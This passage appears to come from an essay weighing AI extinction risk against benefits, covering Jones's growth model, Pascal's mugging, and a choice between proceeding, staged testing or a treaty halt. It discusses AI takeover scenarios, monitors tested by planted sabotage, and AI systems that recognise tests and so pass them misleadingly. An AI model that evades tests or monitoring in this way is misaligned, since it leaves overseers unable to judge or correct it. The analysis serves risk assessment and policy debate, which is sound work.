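In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighed the risk of extinction against economic growth. He supposed that AI would make consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. In his model, people should keep using the AI until that multiple reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the risk. The multiple rises as people get richer, because another purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

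If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, people should continue for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If satisfaction instead levels off towards a maximum, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, which is below 6, so they should not start.

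Jones then considered a single risk that people run once, when they adopt the AI. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| How satisfaction grows with consumption | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds almost the same | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Levels off | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| Levels off faster | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

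If satisfaction has a maximum, even unlimited wealth does not justify a risk much above 7 per cent. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because they directly offset the risk of death. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5 per cent is slightly above the acceptable risk if AI brings only 10 per cent growth, but far below it if AI also halves the death rate.

The choice therefore depends largely on what AI would do for medicine. If slow experiments would hold back an AI inventing weapons, they would also hold back one working on a cure for ageing, which clinical trials would delay further. Jones remarks that the AI most likely to raise living standards enormously is also the one most likely to be dangerous. Someone who expects such obstacles to limit AI should therefore expect both a smaller risk and smaller benefits, at least for some years.

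Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until people have made it safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses, and corrected code from August 2025 shows that a pause is best for some settings. Jones also treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one in ten chance of extinction. As he notes, many people consider extinction worse because it would also prevent everything later generations might do, so they would accept less risk.

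### Pascal's mugging

Counting later generations makes L enormous, which creates a problem that Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In a story Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed man asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal thinks the chance that the man will keep his promise is one in a quadrillion. The man raises his offer until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet, and Pascal hands the wallet over.

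The expected-loss rule has the same weakness. Rearranged, it recommends a precaution whenever

p > C/(r·L)

and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as L grows. If L is 10¹⁶ future lives and a precaution costs the equivalent of a thousand lives and would halve the risk, it is worth taking at any probability above one in five trillion. Anybody who could describe a large enough disaster could then dictate policy.

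Philosophers disagree about the best answer. One is to cap how much any outcome can matter, as Jones does for consumption. Another is Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic. Vast gains can also have the same effect as vast losses. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, suggests that "miracles", meaning small or unknown chances of extraordinary benefits, may mirror worst cases. A tiny chance that superintelligence would create trillions of happy lives could require building it as easily as a tiny chance of disaster could require banning it.

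But the probabilities in this dispute are not tiny by the standards of ordinary life. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent is about one in 260. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is around one in a hundred, and wearing a seat belt to reduce that risk is not a case of Pascal's mugging. The argument also doesn't depend on counting future generations, since a 0.38 per cent chance of killing the 8.2 billion people now alive amounts to about 31 million expected deaths.

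A sceptic who answered that the true chance is one in a trillion would need to be almost certain that the list contained no errors, and nobody has supplied an argument that strong.

The worry is stronger when applied to r, the share of the risk that a precaution removes. A small grant or a single vote might lower the risk by one part in a billion. Someone who justifies such a step by multiplying that figure by trillions of future people is reasoning much as Pascal did, even though the risk itself is substantial. A government that can halve the risk, or even lower it by a tenth, does not have to reason this way.

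### Proceed, test or halt

People who disagree about obstacle lists tend to favour one of three policies: letting companies build more capable AI as fast as they like, having them proceed in stages and stop if tests go badly, or having governments halt the work. A simplified example shows how the choice depends on p. Suppose takeover has a value of −100, success has a value of 10, and a halt, which leaves things as they are, has a value of 0. Proceeding in stages subtracts 1 for tests and delay. The tests catch half of the systems that would take over and raise no false alarms. When they catch one, people stop and gain nothing.

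| Chance of takeover if people simply proceed | Proceed | Stages | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +8.9 | +8.4 | 0 |
| 10% | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| 30% | −23 | −9 | 0 |

Proceeding in stages is the best choice when the risk is between 2 and 15 per cent. Below that range, the losses from testing outweigh the harm it prevents, and above it, too many dangerous systems pass the tests. If the tests caught nothing, the staged policy would always be slightly worse than simply proceeding. With Bostrom's much larger estimate of the benefits, people would go ahead at far higher risks.

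Simply proceeding makes sense for someone who believes that the obstacle list is almost certainly sound, or that the benefits are so large that its soundness hardly matters. A company can abandon this policy at any time before a takeover, though doing so gets harder as customers and armies come to depend on the systems, and nobody can reverse it afterwards.

Proceeding in stages depends instead on the belief that people will discover that an obstacle is false or weak before an AI can exploit it. Each stage should therefore include tests that a particular obstacle could fail. A sceptic who expects slow experiments to hold an AI back could predict how many it will need to solve a new problem in biology, and developers could see whether it manages with far fewer. A sceptic who relies on monitoring could have a team plant acts of sabotage and count how many the monitors miss. Developers would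 have to decide beforehand which results would make them stop, because otherwise they could explain away each failure and add a new obstacle to the list.

Such tests detect extreme dangers more easily than moderate ones. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. If that chance stayed constant, a system with an 80 per cent chance would pass three tests less than 1 per cent of the time. A system with a 20 per cent chance would pass all three about half the time, and one with a 10 per cent chance about three quarters of the time, so three passes would hardly distinguish those two. Real tests could be even less informative if the AI recognises them as tests.

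Yudkowsky and Soares have a more basic objection, which Kraus describes in his review of their book. They argue that an AI people can test safely is one that could not kill them if it failed, so its behaviour is weak evidence about an AI that could. They compare this to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Kraus answers that they don't clearly explain why they expect such a sharp break between weak and dangerous systems. If abilities grow gradually, lessons from one generation may still apply to the next. The two sides disagree about whether obstacles would fail one at a time and in view, or all at once from a common cause. The staged policy works much better in the first case.

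Bostrom broadly favours this approach, but he would go quickly at first and pause late, once a system capable of superintelligence exists and researchers can study it directly. The leading developer could use its lead over its rivals for such a pause, which would end automatically when they caught up. He says that lead is currently a few months at most. A staged policy is also reversible only while developers control the model. They can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers, but they cannot recall published or stolen weights.

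Yudkowsky and Soares propose a halt through an international treaty, under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, a warning that is justified even if a doctor might conceivably save the friend. Supporting a halt does not require their near certainty, since in the simplified example it is the best policy at any probability above 15 per cent. But it does require believing that obstacle lists could well be wrong and that tests would probably not reveal this in time.

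A halt also depends on obstacles, in this case to secret AI projects, and these could have gaps too. Rodriguez and Cox, who describe a plan for a verified agreement between the United States and China, report that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. They estimate that the verification equipment would initially cost under ten billion dollars. A halt therefore looks feasible while AI needs so much hardware, but more efficient training could let developers move the work into buildings that inspectors would not notice.

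A halt is easier to undo than a takeover in that governments can lift it, and Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. But people who die during a halt can't be brought back, and Bostrom lists ways in which it could have lasting effects. Governments might build a surveillance system to enforce the halt and keep using it afterwards, or each new set of leaders might find a reason to wait a little longer. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the halt, AI could also advance much more suddenly once it ended, leaving less time to test whether any obstacle still held.
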